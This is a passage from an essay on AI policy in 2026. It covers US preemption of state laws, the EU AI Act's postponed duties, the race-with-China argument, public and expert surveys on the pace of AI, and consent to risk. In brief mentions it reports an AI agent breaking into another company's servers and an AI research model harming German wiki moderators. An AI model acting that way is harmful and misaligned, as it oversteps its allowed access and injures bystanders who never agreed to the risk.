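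The ten-year moratorium would have removed advance rules without replacing them. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in July 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In its original form, it would stop states from adding their own requirements for these developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Lori Trahan, its Democratic sponsor, proposed in November that stricter state laws should remain in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her version would also expand incident reporting. This expansion would help most with fixing harms after they occur, since outsiders learned of several of the 2026 incidents months late.

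Industry has a reasonable case for a single national law. Matt Schruers, who heads a trade group for technology companies, told a Washington panel on 1 December that some state laws require websites to check users' ages while others restrict the data they would need to do that. He thinks inconsistent rules hurt small companies most. His group's estimate that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035 is weaker evidence. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption, which the group's own economist assumed. A figure for government revenue also leaves out any harm the state laws would have prevented.

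Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, told the same panel that states are "laboratories of democracy" and objected to a proposal to override their laws for three years. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, quotes him as saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Wildavsky's argument for trial and error gives some support to Fiefia's position, because people can learn from mistakes in rules as well as in products. If one state's law drives useful services away, the other 49 can see it happen. States can't be compared this way when a large state's rule binds everyone. A company can offer different chatbot features in Utah, but it can hardly train a separate model for California, so a California rule on training would in practice affect users in every state.

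The states' position was stronger by December 2026. In November, the bipartisan National Governors Association had asked Congress to preserve state authority over consumers, workers and children. Democrats had also won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027.

### Europe postponed its rules

The European Union chose to set rules in advance. Its AI Act, which came into force in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and sets duties for companies that sell "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Before putting such a system on the market, these companies must manage its risks, test and document it, and make sure that people can oversee it. Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025.

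Most of the high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026. A law that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems like the one that ranks applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The delay came partly because the technical standards companies needed to comply were late. A postponement still differs from the American approach, because a company that knows what it must do in 2027 can design for it now.

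Europe has also done more to address harm after release. A revised product liability directive, which member states had to write into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and covers death, injury and medically recognised psychological harm. American courts have not yet settled whether a chatbot is a product, so a European family in the Raines' position would not have to win that argument.

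### The argument from competition with China

The American government might want to accelerate AI even if both claims behind the techno-optimist stance were false. In his foreword to the White House's Action Plan, *Winning the Race* (2025), Trump wrote that global competitors are racing to exploit AI and other new technologies and that the United States must keep "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". On this view, if China builds the most capable systems first, it will gain a military and economic advantage that the United States may never overcome. An American slowdown would then change who takes the risk, and perhaps increase it, even if nobody learns anything from early release.

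Suppose an American system carries a 4% risk of catastrophe if developers rush and 2% if they are careful, while a rushed Chinese system carries 8%. The United States has an 80% chance of finishing first if its developers rush and a 50% chance if they are careful. Being careful would then raise the total risk slightly, from 4.8% to 5%.

But a Chinese official who trusts her own country's developers more can do the same calculation with the countries reversed and conclude that China should rush. If both countries were careful, the Chinese risk also halved, and the United States still had an 80% chance of finishing first, the total risk would be 2.4%, half the risk when both rush. So the argument may be correct for each country taken separately and still lead both to a worse result. It supports racing only if an agreement is impossible, and governments that assume this will not find out whether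 it is true.

The best reply to the objection is that each side would need to be able to check that the other was keeping the agreement, and nobody has shown that this would work for AI. That is a reason to invest in ways of checking, which would be useful even to a government that expected to keep racing.

The argument from competition also justifies less speed than its supporters sometimes want. A country gains a military lead by developing capable systems and keeping them secure. Selling chatbots to the public quickly helps only indirectly, through revenue and experience, and publishing the weights of a leading model gives them to the rival too. A government can also slow its rival instead of hurrying its own companies. But in December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, which is hard to reconcile with the claim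 that the United States must win a race. Supporters of such sales argue that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

### Does the policy rest on doubt about AI?

Winter and Bullock (2026) make a different criticism in *Radical Optionality*, arguing that support for leaving AI to the market usually depends, at least tacitly, on scepticism about how capable AI will become. Christoph Winter directs the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation where Charlie Bullock is a senior research fellow. They published the essay on the institute's website on 20 April.

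They compare AI with nuclear technology. Someone can reasonably think that governments over-regulated nuclear power stations, but hardly anyone thinks private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, would probably have military uses comparable in importance to nuclear weapons. If so, they conclude, some regulation is unavoidable, and only someone who doubts that such AI is coming can be content with no regulation.

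Techno-optimists often expect AI to be extremely powerful. The founders of e/acc look forward to intelligence that surpasses ours. Trump expects AI to eclipse the Industrial Revolution, and in September 2026 he ordered the government to call it "Super Intelligence". The argument for racing China also depends on AI being extremely powerful, because there would be little reason to race for a modest improvement in technology. Narayanan and Kapoor instead expect slow and ordinary effects, but they also want governments to monitor risks and build defences.

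Winter and Bullock's claim is stronger as a demand for consistency. A person who says that AI will decide the balance of power between nations cannot also say that it needs no more oversight than a taxi app. The June 2026 order has the National Security Agency decide which models have dangerous hacking abilities, which suggests that the administration partly accepts this. But the nuclear comparison doesn't show that development should be slower. The United States built the atomic bomb as fast as it could while keeping it out of private hands, so a government can want both speed and strict control.

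Their own proposal is fairly friendly to techno-optimists. They would avoid strict rules for now and spend almost unlimited public money preparing the government to regulate later, by hiring experts, setting up secure testing and obtaining information from developers. They argue that this work has to start early because it takes years. It would also help the government fix problems after release, since officials need to be able to recognise a harm and have the legal power to act on it. They expect the burden on companies to be negligible, but that depends on how much information the government demands.

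### What surveys find

Several surveys have asked people about the pace of AI directly or asked them to weigh it against rules. The Pew Research Center published *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and Gallup ran a survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank. The Sentience Institute, a research group that studies attitudes to digital minds, runs the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a survey by the research organisation AI Impacts of people who had published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals.

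| Survey | Who answered | Question, in brief | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS, 2023 | 1,099 American adults | Is the pace of AI development too fast, fine or too slow? | Too fast 49%, fine 30%, too slow only a few percent |
| AI Impacts, late 2023 | AI researchers, in a survey of 2,778 | What rate of global progress over the next five years would make you most optimistic for humanity? | Slower 35%, current speed 27%, faster 38% |
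| Pew, August 2024 | 5,410 American adults | Will the government go too far in regulating AI, or not far enough? | Not far enough 58%, too far 21% |
| Gallup, spring 2025 | About 3,100 American adults | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as quickly as possible even with fewer rules? | Keep the rules 80%, as quickly as possible 9% |

Few Americans in these surveys want faster AI development, as accelerationists do. It is harder to tell how many want a slowdown, because the share varies with the question asked. In the AIMS survey, 49% called the pace too fast, but about 71% supported regulation that slows AI down. Gallup's question paired slower development with data security, so people mainly worried about stolen bank details would choose the same answer as people who fear human extinction.

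The researchers were almost evenly divided, with slightly more favouring faster progress than slower. They know more about the technology than the public does, but they work in the field and may gain from its growth. Only about 15% of those AI Impacts contacted took part. AI Impacts told them to assume that a change of speed would affect all projects equally. That removes the fear of falling behind a rival, so the 35% who wanted slower progress might not support a slowdown by one country alone. They answered in 2023, long before any AI agent broke into another company's servers. In Pew's 2024 survey of experts, 56% worried more about too little regulation than too much, close to the public's figure.

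In a November 2026 NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates, according to Lau and colleagues. The question combined AI with data centres, which use a lot of land and electricity, and voters could give that answer whether they wanted more AI or less. The poll shows that people care about the subject, but it is poor evidence of how fast they want AI to develop.

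### People who did not choose the risk

Critics of rapid release cite findings like these to argue that if most people want stronger rules and a few companies release their systems anyway, those companies are experimenting on people who did not agree to take part. Wildavsky admitted that his case for trial and error largely ignores who bears the harm. In a Pew survey of 5,023 American adults in June 2025, about six in ten said they wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives.

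The objection is strongest for bystanders. Chatbot users have at least chosen to use the product, though they may not know the risks. The moderators of the German wiki had no dealings with OpenAI's research model and could not have refused to take part. Bystanders like them depend on courts and legislatures, so a policy that weakens state laws and enforcement also weakens their main protection.

Techno-optimists reply that delay also harms people who did not consent to it. A patient whose disease an AI system might have cured did not agree to wait, and Peltzman's study of drug approval suggests that such losses can be large. Requiring unanimous consent for any risk to others would let one objector stop every new technology, while requiring it for every delay would let one impatient patient force a release, so such a strict standard cannot decide the question for either side.

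Many people think there is a moral difference between a developer exposing strangers to a new danger and a cautious government leaving a patient with a disease she already had, because only the developer does something to the people harmed. The difference is smaller than it looks when the government forbids the patient to buy an existing treatment, since the government is then doing something to her too. If the treatment doesn't exist yet and faster AI development only might produce it, the difference is larger.

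For some technologies, people who want to move quickly and people who want to wait can both have what they want. A dying patient can take an experimental drug while a healthier one waits for more evidence, since each bears mainly her own risk. A city can let driverless taxis operate in a few districts first, though pedestrians there still have no individual choice. But when a technology endangers everyone, no one can choose to wait. The best available substitute for individual consent is then a decision by people whom voters can remove. By that standard, a law is better than an accord between a president and six companies, and the Senate's 2025 vote has more authority than an opinion poll.

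Even an elected legislature represents only some of the people affected. Lebanese teenagers and Australian patients cannot vote in American elections, and neither can anyone born after 2026. Nearly all the survey results above also come from Americans, so they can't show whether the rest of the world wants the same pace.

Surveys also cannot establish how dangerous AI is or how much a year of delay would achieve, and these facts largely determine which policy is best. They rarely mention what people would give up by slowing AI down. Someone may tell Gallup that she wants rules even if AI develops more slowly, then change her mind if the interviewer adds that her father's treatment will arrive three years later, or want rules more strongly if the interviewer describes an accident. Until researchers ask people to choose between specific delays and specific risks, majority support for going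 slower is evidence that people distrust those setting the pace, but only rough evidence of how long they would wait.
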